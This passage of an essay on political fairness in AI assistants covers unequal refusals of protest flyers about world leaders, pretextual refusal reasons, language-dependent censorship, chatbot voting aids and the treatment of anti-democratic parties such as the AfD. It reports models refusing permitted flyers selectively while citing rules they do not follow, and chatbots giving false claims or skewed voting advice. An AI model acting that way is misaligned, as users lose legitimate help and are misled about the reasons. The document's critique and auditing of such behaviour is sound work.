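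This problem had barely shown up in earlier tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which mostly covered American politics, and Meta reported very few unequal refusals by Llama 4. A model can evidently treat Democrats and Republicans much alike and still protect some foreign rulers far more than others.

### Flyers against Trump, flyers against Xi

The contrast is starkest in the requests for flyers about named leaders. Three models wrote this many flyers out of five:

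| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, US | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| King Charles III, UK | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 1 | 0 |

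Claude's results for Trump and Xi are unlikely to be luck, even with only five attempts per leader. If Claude had refused five of the ten requests at random, the chance that all five concerned Xi would be 1 in 252.

A developer might defend this pattern to a user in Australia by saying it wants to keep protesters out of prison. That aim is important, and the best version of the defence applies even if the user is not in China. Human Rights Watch reported three cases in 2021 in which police in China had contacted students' families about what the students had done in Australia. A student in Australia who asks for a flyer may not have considered that police could contact her parents.

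The wording of the requests also supports the developer's safety explanation. Each request began with the statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, so when that country was China, the models had reason to think somebody would carry the flyer there. Nothing in the request indicated that the user was in Australia. The Oversight Board warns that models might not help demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China, but it didn't test that request. The models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits the safety explanation because a limerick doesn't have to be displayed in public.

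The connection between refusing and safety is weaker. Someone at a protest in Beijing is already in danger and can write "Xi must go" without an assistant. Refusing might still stop a few people who did not understand the risk, which is probably enough to pass this step of the test.

Even so, the defence fails, because a warning would help those people more than a refusal. The assistant could write the flyer and add that carrying it in China may lead to arrest, that names and contact details should stay off it, and that relatives there may come under pressure. Llama often replied only that it couldn't help, so an inexperienced protester would learn nothing about the danger. If the risk depends on where the protest is, the assistant can also ask for the location. Social media companies have long blocked some posts only in the country whose law forbids them. This still helps that country's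 censors, but it is milder than a worldwide refusal.

The final question is whether the harm prevented outweighs the loss to speech. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not offer their assistants in mainland China, so most people who ask these assistants for a flyer about Xi presumably live somewhere that allows such flyers. A blanket refusal burdens that majority to protect a minority who have mostly gone to some trouble to get access and probably know the risks.

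Refusing to help criticize a ruler because he punishes his critics also gives governments a bad incentive. The more harshly he punishes them, the stronger the safety reason for refusing becomes, and the more the assistant protects him from criticism abroad. The Oversight Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy". The developer didn't make the ruler's law and can't change it, but refusing to write a flyer for a rally in Brisbane has much the same effect as if an Australian court enforced that law, which no Australian court would do.

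For the rally in Brisbane, the assistant should therefore write both flyers and add a warning to the one about Xi. This treats the two flyers differently, but the difference is justified as long as the warning describes the risk and doesn't argue Xi's case. A protest in Beijing is a harder case, but the same answer seems right unless the user plans to put other people at risk without their knowledge.

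### Rules that apply only to some leaders

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes gave reasons other than danger for refusing. When it declined a flyer about Erdoğan, it responded that it couldn't target specific world leaders and that "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it wrote the flyer about Trump every time. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer about Xi on the grounds that it didn't produce content critical of specific world leaders, but it wrote every such flyer requested about six other leaders. Of the ten models, only Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused a flyer. The other eight all sometimes cited a rule against targeting political leaders and at other times wrote flyers that broke it.

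In discrimination law, a pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one, and selective use of a rule is among the best evidence of pretext. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an aircraft maker refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, saying he had helped block the roads to its plant. The Supreme Court accepted that this could be a legitimate reason but said Green must have a chance to show it was a pretext. The Court said evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who did something comparably serious would be especially relevant. The flyers about Trump are the same kind of evidence against the rule about political leaders.

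Showing that a stated reason is false does not establish the real one. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a court that disbelieves an employer's explanation may infer discrimination but does not have to. Models call for even more caution, because the reasons they give for a refusal are poor evidence of what caused it. The inconsistency shows only that the model does not follow the rule it gave. Anthropic may not have lied to anyone, but it still owes users an explanation.

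Google's results make a deliberate company rule less likely. If Google had decided to shield the Thai king from criticism, it would presumably have done so in both its models, yet Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer that Gemini 3 Pro refused. Training differences that nobody chose for their political effect are a more plausible explanation, though the study could not determine why any model refused. The Associated Press asked several companies about the results, and none replied immediately (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*).

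Calvert takes the Board's findings more seriously than the Federal Trade Commission's worry about deliberate steering, because the Board has data and all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical.

Gemini 3 Pro was more consistent about the monarchs of Thailand and Cambodia. Nearly all its refusals mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. That reason is less likely to be a pretext, but it may still be a bad one. Several developers tell users not to break local laws, and a model trained on that instruction may apply Thai law to people who have never been to Thailand.

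Auditors can test whether a safety reason explains a refusal by removing the supposedly dangerous part of the request. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets censored in various countries, and half from prompts considered sensitive in China and rewritten for other countries. For each prompt, another model extracted the topics, and the researchers then asked only whether the tested model could answer questions about them. They counted a refusal at that point as censorship, since a general question about a topic is hardly dangerous. To measure how many refusals disappeared, they calculated:

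S = 1 − R_c / R_r

R_r is the refusal rate for the original prompts and R_c is the rate for the neutral ones. If a model refuses 40% of the original prompts and 10% of the neutral versions, S is 0.75. The 10% refusal rate for neutral prompts is hard to justify on safety grounds. Most of the seven models, all now old, showed some censorship by this measure.

The test can detect a model that won't discuss Xi at all, but it would miss one that discusses him calmly and refuses only to help his critics, which is closer to what the Oversight Board observed. To detect that kind of refusal, an auditor would have to request the same flyer for a protest that doesn't carry the danger, such as one in Brisbane.

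### Refusals that depend on language

A developer that worries about protesters in Russia might treat requests in Russian with more caution. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) tested ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (now Gemini) in Russian, Ukrainian and English. They compared the chatbots' responses to questions about Vladimir Putin's regime with their responses to questions about the Russian opposition and about Ukrainian and American politicians. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search would supply the answer.

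The safety argument is much weaker for these questions than for flyers. Reading an answer about Putin is less dangerous than carrying a placard, and anyone at risk from the answer would have been at risk from the search results too. Language is also a poor guide to location, since millions of Russian speakers live in Ukraine, Israel or Germany. Bard's behaviour generally matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaks connected with the search company Yandex, came from the Russian authorities. This does not show that Google followed the guidelines.

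Bard was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about the regime's opponents, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelensky. Its caution therefore protected the president who had sent troops into Ukraine but did not protect his opponents from false accusations, which a harm-based policy should prevent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer factual errors, though they made more in Russian and Ukrainian than in English.

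These products are several generations old, and refusals do not always favour autocrats. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared 14 models and reports that Gemini's consumer version, with its safety filters, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese figures, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT when asked about people born in Russia. The Russian models also refused most often in Russian, which suggests rules written for a domestic audience.

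Those users may get something worse than a refusal. A researcher writing in the Kyiv Independent asked six AI models about seven well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine. Yandex's assistant, Alice, refused 86% of the questions (six of seven) in English and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian. The figures are rough because there were only seven questions, but they suggest that Alice treats foreign and domestic users differently in a way that no concern for safety would explain.

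Answers can also differ by language even when nobody has imposed a rule. Tang describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers traced such differences to training text that governments had shaped, but found no evidence that any government had meant to influence chatbots. A developer that stops its assistant from refusing questions in Russian may therefore get answers that repeat the state's version, so it would also have to check the answers.

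### Calling an attack terrorism

Some harm-based differences involve only a single word. A developer might tell its assistant to avoid the word "terrorist" for fear of encouraging attacks on the attacker's community or helping a government justify repression. Both fears are reasonable. But an assistant that calls one side's bombers "terrorists" and the other's "militants" has taken a side, and the people who trained it may not notice because they make the same distinction.

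Huff and Kertzer (2017) surveyed Americans about which incidents they classify as terrorism. Respondents were more likely to apply the label to bombings than to hostage-taking, and to attacks meant to change policy than to personal disputes. Motive is a legitimate criterion, because most definitions of terrorism require a political aim. But people have to infer the motive, so they can easily apply the criterion unevenly, and Huff and Kertzer found that the classification depends largely on subjective considerations about the perpetrator. After Dylann Roof, who had posted a racist manifesto online, killed nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, the FBI director said that, from what he knew so far, he did not see the attack as a political act.

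A fair test of an assistant would keep the method, victims and evidence of motive the same and swap only the sides. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does something similar for international conflicts, using pairs of legally identical scenarios in which two countries swap roles. A judge model compares the two answers and rates how much they differ. An extra hedge or loaded term is a small difference. Saying that one country committed a violation but that the other "potentially" did is a noticeable one. The most serious category includes reaching different legal conclusions about identical facts.

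If an assistant fails such a test, the developer can have it describe what the attacker did and say who calls it terrorism and why, as the BBC usually does. This is a milder remedy than banning the word. It reduces the risk of inflaming readers without hiding the accusation from them, and the developer can apply it to every attacker without first deciding whose cause is just.

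## Candidates and parties, including parties hostile to democracy

California's June 2026 primary for governor had 61 candidates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026). Few people would read an answer with a paragraph on each, so an assistant asked about the race had to give some candidates more space than others. Broadcasters and election officials have faced this problem for decades, and courts have worked out which reasons they may use for treating candidates differently.

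### Equal time and its exemptions

Section 315 of the US Communications Act of 1934 contains the equal-time rule. If a radio or television station lets a candidate use its airtime, it must offer equal opportunities to every other legally qualified candidate for the same office. If it sells the governor 30 seconds for $500, her rivals can buy 30 seconds for $500, and if she gets the time free, so do they.

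The station also may not censor what a candidate says. In 1972 J. B. Stoner, a segregationist running for the Senate in Georgia, bought advertisements that contained racial slurs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the rule, refused to let stations reject them.

In 1959 Lar Daly, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, demanded airtime under the rule because news programmes had shown the sitting mayor. The FCC agreed with him, which threatened to make election news impossible, and within months Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events. The FCC later treated debates as news events, so broadcasters could hold one without inviting every candidate.

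The exemptions cover only genuine news judgement, so officials sometimes have to assess a broadcaster's motives. In January 2026 the FCC warned that late-night and daytime talk shows might not qualify. Critics saw the warning as pressure on hosts who mock the president.

Section 315 does not apply to AI assistants, but a similar distinction is useful for them. Drafting a speech for a candidate is much like providing airtime, and an assistant should do it on the same terms for any rival who asks. When an assistant summarises a race, its role is closer to that of a newsroom, which has to choose what to cover.

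### A debate without Ralph Forbes

The leading case on selection is *Arkansas Educational Television Commission v. Forbes* (1998). In 1992, a state-owned television network held a debate between the Republican and Democratic candidates for a seat in Congress. Ralph Forbes, an independent who had collected enough signatures to get on the ballot, asked to take part. The network refused because it did not consider him a serious candidate, and he sued.

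Since the network belonged to the state, the First Amendment applied to it. The Supreme Court ruled against Forbes by six votes to three, holding that the network could exclude a candidate if the decision was reasonable and not based on his views. A jury had already found that the network had not excluded Forbes because of political pressure or disagreement with his opinions. The Court accepted that he had little public support and that news organisations were not covering his campaign.

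Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected that the network's staff had no written criteria. Two years before the 1992 race, Forbes had won almost 47% of the vote in a statewide Republican primary for lieutenant governor. The Republican in the 1992 race won by about three percentage points, so even a minor candidate could have changed the result. Stevens's objection applies more strongly to a language model, because there are no staff to question about its choices. A developer that wants its assistant to say less about minor candidates should define "minor" before it knows who the candidates are.

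Excluding candidates for lack of support is also partly circular, because candidates whom broadcasters leave out find it harder to gain support. The majority worried more that broadcasters might hold no debate if they had to invite every candidate. It pointed out that public television in Nebraska had cancelled a Senate debate in 1996 for that reason.

### Graduated equality in Germany

German law allows a middle option between giving a party equal space and excluding it. Under section 5 of the Parties Act, a public body that offers parties a service, such as poster sites or broadcasting slots, should treat them all equally, but may vary the amount according to each party's importance. Past election results are the main measure of importance, and a party with a group in the federal parliament must get at least half as much as any other party.

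Courts have limited how steep the gradation can be. In a 1974 case on posters, the Federal Administrative Court suggested that each party should get at least 5% of the poster sites and that the largest should get no more than four or five times as many as the smallest. Suppose three parties won 48%, 48% and 4% of the vote and a town has 100 sites. Strict proportionality would give the small party four sites, while a split of 45, 45 and 10 would satisfy the court's guideline.

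Past election results can mislead when a party is new. Before the European election of June 2024, the broadcaster WDR left the five-month-old Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance out of a televised discussion because the party had no seats in the outgoing European Parliament. A court ordered WDR to invite it because it was polling as well as some of the parties WDR had invited.

The American and German rules both allow giving candidates less attention because they have little support, as measured by votes, seats or polls, or because they aren't relevant to the matter at hand, but not because of their viewpoints.

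### How much space a minor party should get

The reason for counting size is scarcity. Ten minutes for Forbes would have been ten minutes fewer for his opponents, while an assistant can always write another answer. The only scarce thing is the reader's patience, and that matters for some questions more than others:

| Request | Should size count? | A fair answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on my ballot? | No | Every name |
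| Compare the parties' housing plans | Yes | More on parties likely to win seats, a line on each of the others, and an offer to expand |
| What does this small party want? | No | As full an account as a governing party would get |
| Which party is closest to my views? | No | A comparison with every party standing |
| Who is likely to win? | Yes | The polls |

A user who names a small party already considers it relevant, so its size doesn't justify a less thorough answer. A party's size also has nothing to do with whether a user agrees with it. A voter who agrees with a party that has 2% support may decide not to waste her vote on it, but she can only make that choice if she knows the party exists.

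### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting aids

Dutch voters have used online voting aids such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas for years. Voters answer policy questions and see which parties gave similar answers. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with these two tools.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV got about 30% of the recommendations and GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%, because the chatbots recommended the PVV to almost anyone with right-wing preferences and GroenLinks-PvdA to almost anyone with left-wing preferences.

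Those percentages alone do not prove a fault, because a perfect tool would also have recommended the two parties most of the time if most of the test voters had held views close to theirs. There is stronger evidence in how rarely the other parties came first. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB or two smaller parties first, even when the input exactly matched one of those parties' positions. The right test for any voting aid is to enter each party's own answers and check that the party comes first.

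Ideology does not seem to explain why the chatbots favoured these two parties, since they sit at opposite ends of Dutch politics. They were the two largest groups elected in 2023, so the models may have been reproducing old coverage. But size does not fully explain the pattern, because the chatbots named the liberal VVD much less often than GroenLinks-PvdA, which had only one more seat. The two parties may also have been favoured because they are well known for standing at one end of the debate. The chatbots were a poor guide to Dutch opinion. The centrist party D66, which they seldom put first, won the most votes a week later, and the CDA won 18 of the 150 seats.

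The authority asked developers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. One of its officials told Euronews (2025) that chatbots should refuse such requests, as they already refuse to help build improvised weapons. The comparison is weak, because a voter who gets a bad recommendation can still read the parties' manifestos. Better data might also solve the problem without refusals. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that election tools should ideally use a curated and verified database of party positions instead of the open web.

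AI tools built to give voting advice have not necessarily done better. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that an AI voting aid was recommending parties that were not standing. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the interior minister wrote that one such site, keus.nl, ran on Claude and that its maker had taken it offline. He said no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids. The government had always stayed out of voting aids because it must be neutral in elections, but he was considering whether it should set standards for them.

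The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings stricter duties on matters such as accuracy. A site like keus.nl might well fall into this category. A general assistant is harder to classify, since its developer can say it never intended the product to advise voters.

### Brazil's ban on suggesting candidates

Brazil has adopted roughly the rule the Dutch authority wanted. In March 2026 its Superior Electoral Court, which runs elections and makes rules for them, barred AI providers from letting their systems suggest candidates, even to users who ask.

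The campaign group Ekō then tested Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok before the October election. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* reports Ekō's allegation, which is not a court's finding, that all four recommended candidates and gave false or misleading information, in breach of electoral law. The summary gives no rates and does not name the candidates who benefited, so it is evidence that the ban did not work but not that the chatbots favoured anyone.

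The ban treats every candidate alike and prevents the kind of steering that the Dutch authority found. But it is not always clear what counts as a suggestion. If a user asks which candidates want to privatise the post office and only one does, a truthful answer names that candidate. The ban has to allow such answers, or it will keep factual information from users.

### Whether refusing every election question is neutral

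A developer can avoid these difficulties by having its assistant decline all questions about elections. Google did almost that in 2024, when Gemini referred users with election questions to Google Search. The policy is neutral between candidates because it applies equally to all of them.

Silence about candidates is unlikely to have neutral results, since it tends to help the candidate voters already know, who is usually the incumbent. In experiments published in 2013, the political scientists Cindy Kam and Elizabeth Zechmeister found that merely exposing people to a candidate's name could raise their support for him.

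Answering can favour well-known candidates too. Velez expects current chatbots to help candidates who appear more often in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Some campaigns have responded by publishing more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. Direct measurements of an incumbent's advantage are scarce, though. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Los Angeles voter whom Claude advised to back the sitting mayor, Karen Bass. This is a single case, and the advice is easily explained because the voter was a liberal who wanted to stop a Republican and had asked for strategic advice.

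Her conversation also shows how weak a refusal can be. Claude at first declined to tell her how to vote, but gave her a recommendation when she asked again for links to progressive groups and strategic options. If rephrasing the question is enough to get a recommendation, the policy mainly restricts people who accept the first answer.

It seems better for a model to decline to choose for the voter but answer every other question, as ChatGPT nearly always did in the Princeton midterm audit. This leaves the decision with the voter, and anyone who asks can still learn about a challenger's record and promises.

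### How well models predict different parties' texts

Some of the advantage may lie deeper than any policy on elections. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026), two French researchers measured how well ten models predicted the words of different parties, using manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. Their main measure is perplexity. For a text t of L tokens to which a model assigns probability P(t):

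PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t))

If a model gives every token in a speech a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4; at 1/8, it is 8. A higher perplexity means the model predicted the speech less well. Because models split text into tokens differently, the researchers also used a version that counts characters.

Using manifestos in ten languages, they ranked five party families by how predictable their texts were to each model, from 4 points for the most predictable to 0 for the least. If all five were equally predictable to a model, each would average 2. Across the ten models, social democrats averaged 3.1, conservatives 2.6, the socialist left 1.9, liberals 1.8 and nationalists 0.6. The nationalists averaged no more than 0.8 with any model.

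Conservatives came well ahead of socialists, so the pattern isn't simply a preference for the left. Party size doesn't explain it either, since Portugal's far-right Chega, whose manifesto the models predicted worst, became the second-largest group in parliament in 2025. Social democrats and conservatives have governed much of Europe since 1945, so models may have been trained on more text like theirs. That would be a kind of incumbency effect, but it would benefit political traditions more than individual politicians.

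Lerner and Yvon define a fair model as one that gives every party's texts the same perplexity. That seems too demanding, because a party with an unusual vocabulary would surprise a fair reader too. A better reason to care is that, in their data, models translated a party's speeches worse when its texts were harder for them to predict, so a Chega voter who needs a translation may get a clumsier one. The ranking of parties also hardly changed between base models and finished ones, which suggests that later training does little to remove the differences. The models are small or old, and the study did not test whether perplexity affects summaries, recommendations or persuasive essays.

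### Parties that would end democracy

All the rules so far treat a party's views as irrelevant, which is hard to accept if the party intends to abolish elections after winning one.

Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had fled to the United States, gave the classic reply in 1937. He argued that fascists had discovered that democracy gave them the free speech, assemblies and seats in parliament they could use to destroy it. He thought persuasion would not stop them, since they relied on emotion and intimidation. Democracies therefore had to become "militant" and restrict such movements by law, for example by banning their militias and, if necessary, the parties themselves. He was willing to suspend basic rights temporarily to save those rights.

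Supporters of treating anti-democratic parties differently often quote Karl Popper. In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he wrote that unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance. But he added that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be most unwise as long as rational argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He reserved force for people who reject argument altogether and teach their followers to answer it with fists or pistols. On that view, an assistant should usually argue with an anti-democratic party's claims, since it is able to offer arguments.

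The main objection to militant democracy is that governments will call their rivals extremists. In 2021 a Moscow court declared Alexei Navalny's organisations extremist, which ended their work in Russia. In 2024 Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the Move Forward party because it had campaigned to soften the law against insulting the king. The party had won more seats than any other the year before. Courts made both decisions, so requiring a court ruling is not enough of a safeguard.

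### Who may declare a party unconstitutional

Germany answers the objection by leaving the decision to a court instead of politicians. Under Article 21 of its constitution, a party is unconstitutional if it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. The government or either house of parliament can apply for a ban, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one, by a two-thirds majority of its judges. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) reports two bans in the court's 75 years, of a Nazi successor party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

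Until the Constitutional Court has ruled on a party, officials have to treat it like its competitors, however much they dislike it. In 2018 the town of Wetzlar refused to let the neo-Nazi NPD use its municipal hall, which other parties were allowed to use. The court ordered the town to hand over the hall, and when the town still refused, the court demanded an explanation.

The court had ruled on the NPD itself a year earlier. It found unanimously that the party wanted to replace the democratic order with a state based on ethnic descent, and that its programme violated human dignity. It still declined to ban the NPD because it saw no concrete sign that the party could succeed. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament.

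A large party gets more poster sites and airtime, but it is also easier to ban if it is hostile to democracy. A weak party may not deserve a place in a debate, and may not be worth banning either.

Parliament responded to the ruling by amending the constitution to let the court cut off an anti-democratic party's public funding without banning it. In January 2024 the court did this to the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years. To cut off funding, the court does not have to find that the party might succeed. Die Heimat can still campaign and stand for election.

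In *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state need not wait until a party that threatens democracy has taken power and begun to act before intervening. Refah, an Islamist party, had won the most seats in Turkey's 1995 election and led a coalition government from 1996. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in 1998. The European judges unanimously upheld the decision because Refah's leaders had proposed separate legal systems for different religious communities, had wanted to introduce sharia, and had not ruled out force. The court asked whether the danger was sufficiently imminent, whether the leaders' statements could fairly be attributed to the party, and whether those statements together gave a clear picture of an undemocratic society.

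Critics consider the evidence thin because Refah had governed for a year without introducing any of this. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had recommended in 1999 that states ban only parties that use or advocate violence. The ban also achieved little. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Refah's former mayor of Istanbul, helped found a new party in 2001 that won the election the next year.

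### The AfD's status in December 2026

Alternative for Germany (AfD) is the largest opposition party in the federal parliament, so its case matters far more than the NPD's. It concerns a classification by the domestic intelligence agency, not a ban. In May 2025, the agency moved the AfD from the middle of its three levels of scrutiny for parties, "suspected case", to the highest, "confirmed right-wing extremist". The agency's main reason was that the party defines the German people by descent and regards citizens with roots in Muslim countries as less than equal.

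The AfD sued, and on 26 February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop using the higher label until the case is decided. According to *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD* (Shelton and Hallam, 2026), the judges saw evidence of potentially unconstitutional positions within the party, such as demands to ban minarets, but not enough to establish that these positions dominated the party as a whole.

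In *Köln: Verhandlung über AfD-Einstufung im März* (Knauth, 2026), a court spokesman said the main hearing would begin on 10 March 2027. Either side can appeal afterwards. Meanwhile, the AfD remains a suspected case, a status a higher court confirmed in 2024. Some state branches are classified differently because each state has its own agency. *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos* (Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, 2026) reported in October that the party's Lower Saxony branch had lost an interim appeal against a higher classification.

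According to VG Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), the AfD argued in its Cologne complaint that politicians from the centre-right CDU/CSU had made similar statements about descent and Islam, and that it was unlawful to hold these against the AfD alone. This concern also applies to AI assistants. An assistant that calls a statement extremist when an AfD politician makes it should say the same when a Christian Democrat makes it.

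Banning the AfD is a separate matter with a stricter test. The debate over a ban has grown because the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund could soon become premier of Saxony-Anhalt and the party's first head of a state government. Gaugele (2026) reported in *AfD-Regierungschef?* that the federal justice minister called in December for a systematic review of whether to apply for a ban. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites a May poll in which 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

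### What an assistant may do before a court has ruled

An assistant can describe official findings if it says who made them, when, and what has happened since. "The AfD is a confirmed extremist party" was the intelligence agency's position in May 2025, but after February 2026 it is at best out of date. A model trained between those dates will repeat the claim unless it looks up the current position. The Cologne court's injunction binds only the agency, so an assistant may still report the 2025 classification if it also reports the injunction. It should include both the court's evidence against parts of the party and its doubts about the party as a whole.

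One purpose of the classification is to inform the public. In a judgment published on North Rhine-Westphalia's justice portal, Justiz NRW, the court that confirmed the AfD as a suspected case held that observing a party serves both to prepare for sanctions and to provide information about anti-constitutional forces before they become a danger. An assistant that left out the findings to seem neutral would withhold facts that many voters consider important.

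Context should be relevant to the question. An assistant should mention the classification when a user asks whether the AfD threatens democracy or what to know before voting for it, but not when a user asks what the party would do about pensions. Attaching the warning to every mention of the AfD would be the same mistake as adding a caveat to a politician's true statements because some of his others were false. The rule should also apply across the political spectrum. The agency has long listed the Communist Platform, a group within Die Linke, as extremist. An assistant that mentions the AfD's status when asked about the party's attitude to the constitution should mention that listing when asked the same about Die Linke.

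An assistant should set out the cases for and against banning the AfD. The question is politically contested, and a model that pressed for a ban would be campaigning against a party on the ballot.

Withholding help is the hardest step to justify. A developer could argue that refusing to write an AfD leaflet merely denies the party a benefit, as the 2024 ruling did to Die Heimat, and that the party's own staff can write the leaflet. Germany's rules on equal treatment of parties also do not directly bind private companies such as the developer. In 2012 the country's highest civil court held that a spa hotel could bar Udo Voigt, a long-time leader of the NPD, from future stays because of his politics, though it had to honour a booking it had already confirmed.

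A widely used assistant has more influence on elections than a spa hotel. In May 2019, days before a European election, the Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to unblock the page of Der III. Weg, a tiny neo-Nazi party, until election day. The judges did not settle the underlying legal question, but they thought the party would lose too much if its page stayed blocked and it later won the case. A developer that refuses to help with the AfD's leaflets also imposes a sanction that the German government itself could not. Die Heimat lost its state funding only after years of proceedings in which it could answer the evidence, and the AfD keeps its funding until a court rules otherwise.

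Before a ruling, an assistant should write an AfD candidate's leaflet on pensions as well as it writes a Green candidate's. It can decline a leaflet as harmful if the text calls for stripping citizens of their rights because of their descent, provided it would decline the same text for any other party.

Loewenstein would object that democracies lose by waiting for a judgment while the party grows. The risk is real, but a refusal by one assistant does little to reduce it and gives the party a grievance to campaign on. It also leaves the decision to a company that holds no hearings and publishes no reasons. Accurate answers about what a party's leaders have said and what courts have found reach many of the same voters without these drawbacks.

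A ban by an independent court can justify treating a party differently. In Germany, spreading propaganda for a banned party is a crime, and an assistant can reasonably refuse to produce it there while still explaining the party's history. Developers would have to decide which courts deserve this deference, and they should look at what the party proposed. The NPD wanted to deny some citizens equal membership of the state. Move Forward wanted parliament to amend a criminal law. That is a normal use of parliament's powers, so an assistant should go on helping people who argue for the amendment.
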